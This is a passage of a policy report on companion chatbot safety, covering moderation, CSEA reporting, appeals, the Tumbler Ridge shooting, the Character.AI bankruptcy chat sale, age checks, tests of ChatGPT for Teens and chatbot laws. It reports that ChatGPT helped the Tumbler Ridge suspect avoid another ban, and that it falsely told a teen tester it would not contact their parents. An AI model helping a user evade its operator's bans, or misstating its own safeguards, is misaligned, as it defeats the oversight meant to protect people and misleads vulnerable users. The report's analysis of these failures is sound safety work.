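The rest of their workload is unknown, because eSafety did not publish how many reports Character.AI rejected or how many automated flags its moderators reviewed. If one in a thousand of the company's 12 million monthly users, a figure from a year later, needed one review a month, there would be 400 extra cases a day. Each moderator on duty would have about 35 more cases, or nearly six hours' work at the same speed. This estimate supports eSafety's view that the team was small for the number of users, but it depends heavily on how many flags a person reviews.

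Someone also has to be available at night to handle emergencies. Keeping one moderator on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. Character.AI could have kept about three moderators on duty around the clock. Chai would have struggled to keep one on duty, and Nomi would have needed most of its seven employees to do so.

Reviewers can also check characters before anyone flags them. EverAI, which runs an adults-only companion platform, tells job applicants that an ethics and compliance officer reviews new features and characters before release. Such review is easier for a company that designs its own characters than for one whose users create thousands a day.

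### Sanctions and reports for child abuse material

The four companies responded very differently when someone tried to generate CSEA.

| Company | Response to the user | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Ban or suspension if new CSEA appeared in a reply, but not if it appeared only in the user's message | Reported known CSEA in users' messages to NCMEC, but not new CSEA |
| Chai | A substitute model refused and condemned the request | Did not state that it reported |
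| Nomi | Told users to stop, and suspended repeat offenders for seven days | Did not state that it reported |
| Chub AI | For detected images, removed them, warned that the conduct was criminal and deleted the account | Reported detected images to an enforcement authority |

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives companies' reports through its CyberTipline. A classifier or a person has to recognise new abuse material because it is not yet in the fingerprint databases of confirmed images. This material may concern a child whom nobody is looking for yet.

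Nomi suspended people who repeatedly tried to create such material for seven days, after which they could return. A temporary suspension would be defensible while a person checked whether the filter had made a mistake, but a mistake was much less likely after repeated attempts. EverAI says its moderators review flagged accounts and permanently block users who try to create such material.

Character.AI's rule is also hard to defend, because a request is better evidence of what a user wants than a reply, which the model may have produced unprompted. The company may have worried about banning people for ambiguous messages, but that is a reason to have a moderator read them. Chub AI described the strictest response of the four, but could apply it only to images it detected, and it relied on a blocklist for new CSEA in users' requests.

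Chai and Character.AI also told eSafety that they removed content and banned the account when users reported CSEA, self-harm or pornographic images. At Chai, a report from another user could therefore lead to a ban, whereas the company refused requests that its own classifier caught in private chats. Banning someone over a self-harm image is risky because that person may need help.

US companies must legally report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as they find it. That duty mainly covers images and video, while Australia's definition of CSEA also includes text, and its rules require companion services to report both known and new material. A company could therefore comply with US law but breach Australia's rules by failing to report a written scene. eSafety's findings show only that neither Chai nor Nomi mentioned making reports, so it remains unclear whether either company broke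 US or Australian rules.

Reports about purely fictional text could take investigators' time away from cases involving real children. Moderators can help by prioritizing chats with signs of a real child, such as a photograph, a name or a user's claim to have access to a child.

### Second reviews and appeals

An operator can ask a second moderator to review a case before taking action that is hard to undo. The results depend heavily on whether the two must agree. Suppose each moderator recognises 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are independent.

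| Rule for acting | Real violations acted on | Harmless cases acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Either one is enough | 99% | 19% |

Bans should require both moderators to agree, because a mistaken ban takes away an innocent user's companion, but either moderator should be able to order an urgent check on someone who may be suicidal. Both moderators will find the same chats confusing, so a second review helps less than the table suggests. It helps least if the second moderator can see the first one's answer.

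An appeal lets the user supply context the moderators lacked, such as the fact that a threat came from a novel. Lan Gao and colleagues studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation, according to the University of Chicago. Few companies explained exactly how to appeal. Users complained that explanations were generic, identical requests got different results and appeals could be extremely slow. One said they gave up on the tool because they were "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings". People who post about moderation on Reddit are more likely than other users to be unhappy with it, so the study is better evidence of what problems occur than of how common they are.

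According to an OpenAI help page, someone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT can edit it or appeal from within the product if it is flagged. The page also says that the company bans ordinary users only for egregious behaviour, in very limited circumstances, but does not mention how they can appeal.

The operator should keep a banned user's companion and chat history until the appeal is over, because reinstating an empty account would restore very little. The user also needs a way to appeal from outside the app. The ban notice should state which rule was applied and, where it is safe, which message broke it. A moderator who was not involved in the ban should decide the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should restore the account and correct the chat's label in the training data.

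The share of appeals that succeed is a useful warning sign but a poor estimate of how often moderators are wrong. Some wrongly banned users will not appeal because they are embarrassed to have a stranger reread their erotic chats, while people who broke the rules may appeal anyway.

### What the work does to reviewers

Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to US moderators who said that the work had harmed their mental health. Much of that work involved images and videos. Moderators of companion chatbots read more text, which is often less graphic but can be more intimate. They may read weeks of messages from a person in despair, decide whether to intervene and never learn whether that person survived. There is little research on how this affects moderators.

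Operators can reduce some of the strain on moderators by limiting how long anyone works on child abuse and suicide cases in a day, blurring images until a moderator chooses to view them, and paying for counselling that is kept confidential from managers. Speed targets are especially harmful here because they penalize moderators for reading enough of a chat to understand it. Contractors, who made up most of Character.AI's moderators, need the same protection as employees.

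An AI summary could spare moderators from reading every distressing message, but it might leave out the one line showing that a threat was real. Moderators can safely use a summary to decide which case to open first, but they still need to read the messages before issuing a ban or filing a police report.

Moderators' strain also affects users, because an exhausted moderator may stop noticing danger or start to see it everywhere. The Pulitzer Center reported that the group that read ChatGPT's most disturbing conversations was tiny and could not keep up. Its members therefore had little chance to take breaks from the worst material.

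### When a company calls the police or a relative

#### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. A human reviewer then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that this was because the company found no "credible and imminent planning".

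OpenAI's systems flagged the account owner's conversations several times in the month it banned the account, according to Owen and Hayes in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the company banned her for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities". Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

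OpenAI first described its review process in detail in August 2025, two months after the ban. Its reviewers could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

After the attack, the Canadian government summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Justice minister Sean Fraser threatened government action if the company did not change its practices very quickly, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. O'Leary replied with several changes, some of which OpenAI had begun months earlier:

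- Reviewers could refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, means and time. Mental health and behavioural experts would help with difficult cases.
- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems used to detect possible violence.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who opened new accounts.

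O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The last change was necessary because the suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. After the ban, the company could no longer see activity on the banned account, but she could still use ChatGPT. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) cites an investigation that found the chatbot had helped her avoid another ban.

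OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the attack. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October, the province's privacy commissioner said OpenAI was challenging an order to hand over documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

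Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting without knowing what the police would have done with the chats. The case is stronger evidence against requiring danger to be imminent before a referral. OpenAI's reviewers may have been right in June that no attack was close, and under the rule they had no reason to refer someone who might become dangerous months later.

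#### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

The idea of a duty to warn comes from therapy. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that when a patient seriously threatens someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. One argument for extending a similar duty to chatbot companies is that by the time a reviewer bans an account for violence, the company has read the evidence and judged it serious, and possibly no one else knows about it. A law would also apply to operators that have never written a referral policy, which may include small companion companies. Owen and Hayes want Canada to bring consumer chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act immediately.

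A moderator usually has only text from a stranger, whereas a therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and can ask what they meant. Violent talk is far more common than violence, so even careful reviewers would report some people who were never going to hurt anyone. A mistaken report can lead to arrest. Such mistakes are more likely on companion apps, where users write murder scenes for entertainment. If the law punished companies for failing to report a threat but never for reporting the wrong person, they would have a strong incentive to report almost everything.

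The case for privacy is partly about safety. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't bear to tell a person. If they expect it to alert the police, they may tell no one, and the chatbot has no chance to calm them or persuade them to get help. Experts quoted by BetaKit urged caution over a new reporting law.

A narrow duty seems better than either extreme. A company would have to make a referral when trained reviewers who had read both sides of the conversation found a credible threat to a real person. They would look for signs such as a real person's name, a real place or preparations that continued after the role-play stopped. The threat would not have to be imminent, but dark fiction or anger would not be enough. The law could protect reviewers who reasonably decided not to report, and require companies to publish how many referrals they made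 and how many turned out to involve no real danger. The second number is needed to judge whether OpenAI's looser criteria are working.

#### Suicide and relatives

When a user threatens only themselves, the police may reach them in time, but an unexpected visit can also frighten a person in crisis and teach them not to confide in the app again. The operator may also not know where to send help, because many accounts have only an email address and an IP address that gives a rough location. A reviewer should therefore first try to get the user to contact emergency services or someone nearby, and call the police only when there seems to be immediate danger to life.

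A relative may be able to help more gently, but operators rarely know whom to call, and the relative could be the person the user fears. Adults could choose an emergency contact when they join and specify what would justify calling that person. Without that consent, contacting a relative could reveal a user's sexuality, illness or plan to leave an abusive partner.

### What happens to the chats afterwards

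Operators that review chats have reasons to keep them. Moderators need them for appeals, engineers use them to retrain filters, and investigators may ask for them. Closer monitoring creates more records. Earlier in 2026, Character.AI promised stronger oversight of conversations on its platform, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The assets for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile and an internet address, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The data also included Character.AI's risk scores for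 users it had flagged. If a high score meant that someone had talked about suicide, a new owner could use these safety scores to identify vulnerable people.

#### The states' objections

The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million. The company had been set up the day before Character.AI selected it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order to move users' chats without asking for their consent again. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour users' requests to delete their data, and could have resold the data.

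Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that forty-two attorneys general objected to the auction. The Illinois Attorney General noted that Character.AI's policy had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The coalition argued that state law forbade the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those that users had written as minors. It also said that the platform could not change owners without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require.

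Character.AI also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if the company named the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

#### The auction and the company's answer

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of Character.ai's technology, but not to its user chats.

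Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the information is moving with the platform so that users can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption. This is a fair point, since many adults would be distressed to lose a companion they had talked to for years. Excluding under-18 accounts from the sale also meets one of the states' main demands.

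The exclusion may not cover all children's chats. A 14-year-old who gave a false age has an account that looks like an adult's. Someone who joined at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account containing a minor's conversations. The announcement does not address either case or say what will happen to the excluded data. It says the buyer is "committed to maintaining" Character.AI's privacy standards, but lists no binding limits on what the buyer may do with adults' chats.

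Excluding the chats from the sale would not remove their influence on the models being sold. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) points out that models can retain personal information from their training data and people can sometimes recover it. Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from. Jones wants the court to have those records reviewed before any sale. He cites two cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including children's data collected through Kurbo, a weight-management programme. Destroying Character.AI's models would be much more disruptive, because the characters that adult users talk to depend on them.

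The court has not yet ruled on the sale. It moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete the deal around the end of the month if the judge approves it. In November, the US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman whose work the judge can use.

Other operators can reduce this risk well before they run out of money. Once a moderator dismisses a flag, the operator can delete its copy of the chat and the risk score within weeks, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. It can keep evidence for a ban only until the appeal period ends, and store it separately from training data. It can also give users a contractual right to delete their chats before any new owner receives them.

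## Checking age and setting rules for minors

Stricter filters and parental alerts can protect teenagers only if the operator knows which users are teenagers. Operators find this out through age assurance, which means verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. They must then either give minors a more limited chatbot or bar them from using it.

### Five ways to check age

| Method | How it works | Privacy cost | Minors wrongly let in | Adults wrongly shut out |
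|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birthdate | The user types a date at sign-up | Very low | Any child willing to lie | Few |
| App-store rating | The store labels an app 18+ and may block downloads on a child's device | Low | Children whose device has no parental controls, or who use the website | Adults sharing a family device |
| Inference from behaviour | A model looks for signs of age in how someone uses the service | Continuing analysis of the account | Teenagers whose habits look adult | Adults whose habits look young |
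| Face estimate | A model estimates age from a live selfie | A face image, often sent to another company | Teenagers who look older | Adults who look younger |
| Identity document | A company reads the date of birth and may match the photo to a selfie | Name, face and document | Teenagers using someone else's document | Adults who have no document or won't share it |

An operator that only asks for a birthdate can't calculate an error rate, because it has nothing to compare the answers with. eSafety considers asking for a birthdate inadequate by itself. In its survey, 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion or assistant app meant for adults. The share of children who could get past a birthdate question must be far higher, since many of the other 95% probably never tried.

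App-store ratings were not much better in late 2025, when Apple's age checks worked only if parental controls were on. Apple announced tighter checks for adult apps in Australia in February 2026.

OpenAI infers users' ages from their behaviour. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists account age, active hours, usage patterns and the user's stated age among the signals. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general conversation topics. The system applies the teen settings when the age estimate is uncertain.

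ChatGPT's age-detection model at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. The 12% does not include adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who resented having to give more personal details to get out, but these complaints don't show how often the error occurs.

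Guessing a user's age from the topics they discuss may work less well on a companion app. An adult writing a boarding-school romance talks about exams and dormitories, while a 14-year-old playing a ship's captain may never mention school.

There is better public data on the accuracy of estimating age from faces. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of about three years on visa photographs, and errors were usually larger for women's faces. Newer systems may be more accurate.

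An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so the mistakes come from borrowed or forged documents and from adults who have no document. ChatGPT users proving they are adults go through Persona, an outside company that asks for a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Keeping identity records separate from chats matters even more for a companion app, where a leak could connect someone's legal name to their erotic chats.

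### An estimator near the 18-year line

Suppose a face estimator is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within three years of the true age. If the errors follow a bell curve, the service would treat these shares of users as adults:

| True age | Adult if estimate is 18 or over | Adult if estimate is 21 or over |
|---|---|---|
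| 13½ | 7% | 0.6% |
| 15½ | 20% | 3% |
| 17½ | 43% | 12% |
| 18½ | 57% | 20% |
| 20½ | 80% | 43% |
| 25½ | 99% | 93% |

With the cut-off at 18, the age estimator does little better than chance for people within six months of their eighteenth birthday. Raising the cut-off to 21 keeps out most 17-year-olds and nearly all 13-year-olds, but it also turns away four in five people aged 18½.

An operator can use the higher cut-off to let obvious adults through and ask everyone else for a document. Most people over 25 then never have to show one, and the adults who do are mainly in their late teens and early twenties. The operator should also limit retries. If each attempt were independent, a 17½-year-old with three tries at the higher cut-off would have a 32% chance of getting in.

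A vendor's overall error rate can hide this problem, because almost any estimator does well on a test full of 12-year-olds and 40-year-olds. The operator should ask the vendor for separate results for 16- and 17-year-olds and for 18- to 20-year-olds.

### A separate service or no service

Operators that offer minors a separate service usually combine stricter filters with fewer characters and some role for parents. Operators can instead exclude minors from the product or from its open-ended chat. Both strategies need the same age check. An adult mistaken for a minor gets a more restricted chatbot if the operator has a separate service for minors, and loses access if it excludes them. A minor who passes as an adult gets the adult product in either case.

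Excluding minors also gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age than offering a teen version would, because a 15-year-old who tells the truth can't chat at all. Those who lie successfully miss any extra protection the operator has built for their age.

#### What four companion operators did

eSafety found that none of the four companies it questioned had robust age assurance between July and September 2025. They relied on app-store ratings, stated ages or both.

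| Company | When it found a user below its minimum age | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Permanent ban or suspension | Introduced age checks in Australia and ended chat for under-18s there in early 2026 |
| Chai | No action | Ended free access in Australia by 8 March 2026 |
| Chub AI | Permanent ban or suspension | Blocked Australian users from 1 October 2025 |
| Nomi | Permanent ban or suspension | Reported improvements to age assurance, either made or planned |

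Chai did not enforce the minimum age in its terms, even when it knew a user was too young. It later put its characters behind a paid subscription in Australia, which will deter some children, but paying does not prove that someone is an adult. Nomi penalized being too young (a permanent ban) more harshly than repeated attempts to generate CSEA (a seven-day suspension).

#### Character.AI's change of strategy

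Character.AI first tried a separate service for minors, with a stricter model and fewer characters to choose from. It also gave parents some controls and information about their child's use, and notified under-18s after an hour on the service.

On 29 October 2025, a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower that limit. Teenagers could still use characters in more structured formats such as stories and videos. Four weeks was far more notice than Replika's users got in 2023, but it was still short for a teenager who had come to depend on a character.

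The effects are much less clear than the dates. Neither eSafety's report nor *An Update on Character.ai*, the company's bankruptcy announcement, gives the number of teenagers who moved to other apps or stayed by passing as adults. The number of minors' accounts in the bankruptcy sale can't be used instead, because an account can remain after its owner loses interest. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was still losing a lot of money in October 2026. Those losses don't show how much the ban cost, because the company was also dealing with lawsuits and had made other changes to its product.

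eSafety's survey can't settle the matter either, because it took place around the time Character.AI was closing chat to Australian minors. Repeating the survey, with a question about which apps children had switched to, would give much better evidence.

### ChatGPT's teen version

Many more children use ChatGPT than any companion app, and some use it for the same purposes. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a teen version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users get it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates they are under 18. It is the same app with different settings, instructions and classifiers.

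Several of ChatGPT's rules for minors would suit a companion service. The chatbot should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. A parent whose account is linked to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but cannot read the chats.

#### How Common Sense Media tested it

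In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media and technology for families, published *ChatGPT for Teens*, a report on testing by its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the new version launched and half after. It repeated the same prompts on similar accounts to find out what the new version had changed. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource.

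ChatGPT refused explicit requests for sexual or romantic role-play and generally did not facilitate self-harm or disordered eating. It was less reliable at directing teenagers toward help. The table shows what its replies to the 201 prompts contained.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
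| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A question to the user | Nearly all | 13% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts. Losing the questions may matter as much, because many of them checked the user's safety, for example by asking whether the user felt faint right now.

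The institute acknowledges that OpenAI's underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. The institute also did not measure how often its raters agreed. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the finding and says its own larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. Both results could be correct if more teenagers saw a hotline overall while ChatGPT named one less often in reply to these particular prompts.

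The test also found that ChatGPT refused to play along with "I want to kiss you" but answered as a partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" Companion operators should look for the same gap in their own filters, because a filter that looks for romantic words will miss messages that only assume a relationship. When a tester mentioned that friends thought they talked to it too much, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same reply it had given before the launch.

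#### The missing parental alerts

In a separate test, more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no parental alerts, even though testers posing as four teenagers aged 13 to 17 explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

The institute received four alerts in its other testing, all on accounts it had used for crisis prompts for weeks. Before the launch, it sent 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource from one account and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The other two alerts came after the launch, both within an hour of testing on crisis topics. None of the four showed when the conversation had happened. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

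OpenAI has another explanation for the missing alerts. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were active. The accounts that did trigger alerts had been in use for weeks, so those alerts fit either explanation. The most useful evidence is the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. The institute says there were some but not how many. Alerts about eating disorders did not launch until 10 September, so earlier conversations about them could not have triggered one.

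Even if OpenAI is right, its design left a gap of several hours that parents had not been told about. A parent may well link the accounts on the evening they become worried. The app should show whether alerts are active yet, and each alert should give the time of the conversation. For comparison, the institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

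More alerts would not help every child. One of the fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger. An operator could let teenagers choose another trusted adult as well, and have a trained person review cases where home may be unsafe. The operator also has to be honest about the alerts. On one linked account with notifications on, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact their parents. A teenager who believes that and later learns it was false has good reason not to confide again.

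Teenagers decide whether to link their account to a parent's and can unlink it at any time. Testers could also get around Quiet Hours by changing a setting on the device.

#### Age prediction in the test

The institute also registered several accounts with an age of 19 and had testers behave like much younger users. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, the testers discussed middle school, puberty and summer camp, and said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged their age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

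OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction, so the test was too short to show that the system would never have worked. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use something close to the adult version, even with the weaker temporary protections that OpenAI says it applies. Waiting makes sense for vague signals such as hours of use, but when a user explicitly says they are a minor, a service could apply teen protections at once while it checks. A few adults would be restricted by mistake, such as those writing a 13-year-old character, but they could remove the protections by proving their age.

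ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. This is a possible conflict of interest, though Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until its protections work.

### Whether to exclude minors

The institute does not object to teen versions in principle. Before its test, it called distinct, age-appropriate versions the right direction in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. It argues for exclusion because parents should not have to rely on safeguards that fail when tested, and may be less watchful if they wrongly believe those safeguards work.

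The argument is stronger for companion apps, whose main purpose is the relationship. Teenagers are still learning to cope with disagreement and disappointment, and the institute argues that a companion that is always warm and available gives them no practice. This is plausible, but the test did not measure it. MIRROR-Eval provides more direct evidence. It found that companion apps responded worse than the general assistants to simulated users in a suicidal crisis, including a 13-year-old girl.

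In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against banning minors and against checking every user's age. Ambrose warns that bans cut children off from useful tools, and would instead have device makers offer a "child flag" that a parent can switch on once. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content, without collecting anyone's identity documents.

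A child flag would reduce adults' privacy very little, but it protects only children whose parents turn it on. In eSafety's survey, fewer than half of the parents whose children had used a companion knew about it. The institute also says parental controls don't help most families, because parents don't understand or adopt them. The flag would be useful alongside an operator's own checks but a poor replacement for them.

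Barring minors from chatbots can cut some of them off from support. Among Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 22% had chatted about feelings or challenges in their life and 20% had sought advice about their mental health or wellbeing. Far more of these children had used assistants than companions, so closing companion apps to minors would leave most of this support in place, but closing ChatGPT to them would not. The loss could still be serious for an individual teenager. Children with a diagnosed mental health condition were more likely than others to have used a companion, so a companion ban would affect a larger share of them, both by protecting them and by removing support.

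Whether a ban makes teenagers safer depends on where they go next. A teenager who left Character.AI for Chub AI would be moving to a platform that gave more unsafe answers in tests by Wei and colleagues. Grok also offers companions, and Common Sense Media (2026) found that it was poor at identifying users under 18. But a teenager who switched to ChatGPT might be better off, because GPT-5.5 did far better than Character.AI in MIRROR-Eval.

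**Identity checks for adults.** Asking for a birthdate doesn't burden adults, but it keeps out very few determined teenagers, so an effective ban means that many young adults have to show their face or a document. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* calls asking for ID "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. Adults have good reason to worry, since Character.AI's bankruptcy put its users' chats up for sale despite earlier assurances. An operator can reduce the risk by having another company do the check, keeping only a record that the user is over 18, and storing nothing that links the account to a document.

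On this evidence, operators have good reason to exclude minors from open-ended companion chat for now, and weaker reason to exclude them from general assistants. They should reconsider if a companion chatbot for teens does well in independent tests of its crisis replies and alerts. Some minors will get past any practical age check, so the adult service also has to respond safely when a user says they are 14.

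## Showing regulators and courts that the safeguards work

A regulator or a court may ask an operator to prove that its filters, crisis replies and age checks work as claimed. Most of the laws in force in December 2026 require certain safeguards but set no standard for how well they must perform. Several laws that take effect in 2027 require more evidence.

### What the laws in force require

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Australia has standards for unlawful material and codes for age-restricted material, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026.

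| Law | Detect | Refer | Disclose | Check age | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm | To crisis services | At the start of a chat (once a day is enough) and every three hours | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Implied by the duty to refer | To crisis services | If a user could take the chatbot for a human; always to known minors, with reminders every three hours | No | Yearly, from 1 July 2027 |
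| Australia, codes and standards | Prevent unlawful and harmful content, and test regularly | Clear ways to seek help | Not among the main duties eSafety lists | For the highest-risk features | Known and new CSEA |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | That the user is talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | No | No |

The two American laws define a companion differently. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a chatbot is an AI companion only if it remembers earlier chats, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes chatbots designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. California defines a companion as a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. ChatGPT is therefore more likely to be covered in California than in New York.

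New York's duty mainly concerns what the user writes, while California's also requires the operator to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content in the chatbot's replies, and to publish its details. Showing a hotline number would not be enough to meet California's duty if the chatbot's character was encouraging the user's plan for suicide or self-harm.

Neither law sets a minimum share of messages about suicide or self-harm that operators must detect. A word list that catches "I want to die" but misses "I don't think I can do this any more" might or might not count as a reasonable effort in New York. An operator that never checks users' messages for self-harm, which was Chub AI's practice before Article 47 took effect, would find it very hard to argue that it complies.

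China's internet regulator proposed a more demanding duty in draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the operator would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Operators would need staff on duty day and night.

#### What California will count

From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state will publish the data. A high number could mean that the detector identifies most of the users who are at risk, that it constantly interrupts users who are fine, or that the app is popular.

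The hypothetical app described earlier, with a million weekly users, would issue about 11,300 referrals a week at its lower threshold and 2,050 at its higher one. The lower threshold produces more than five times as many referrals but reaches only 29% more people who are really at risk. An operator judged only on the number of referrals could lower the threshold to make its record look better, or raise it to make its users look healthier.

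SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An operator would benefit from publishing its detector's precision and recall next to the count, though the law does not require them.

### Stricter rules from 2027

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Two of these laws, Oregon's and Washington's, take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that both add limits on engagement techniques and, like California's, let individuals sue.

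Connecticut's law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a protocol for responding, but sources disagree on when it takes effect. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026 for the law, while Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for its companion provisions. Tech Jacks Solutions also has the wrong start date for Washington, so a cautious operator should assume that Connecticut's duties already apply.

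#### New York's ban on unsafe features

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a second law. It takes effect on 1 January and prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. The law firm Fox Rothschild's list of these features includes replies that suggest the chatbot is human, imply that it has a relationship with the user, or flatter the user.

New York's law covers far more than companion apps. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it applies to generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, and a customer-service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else. The law also protects every user whose age the company has not checked. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to prove age, including at least one that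 does not require government identification.

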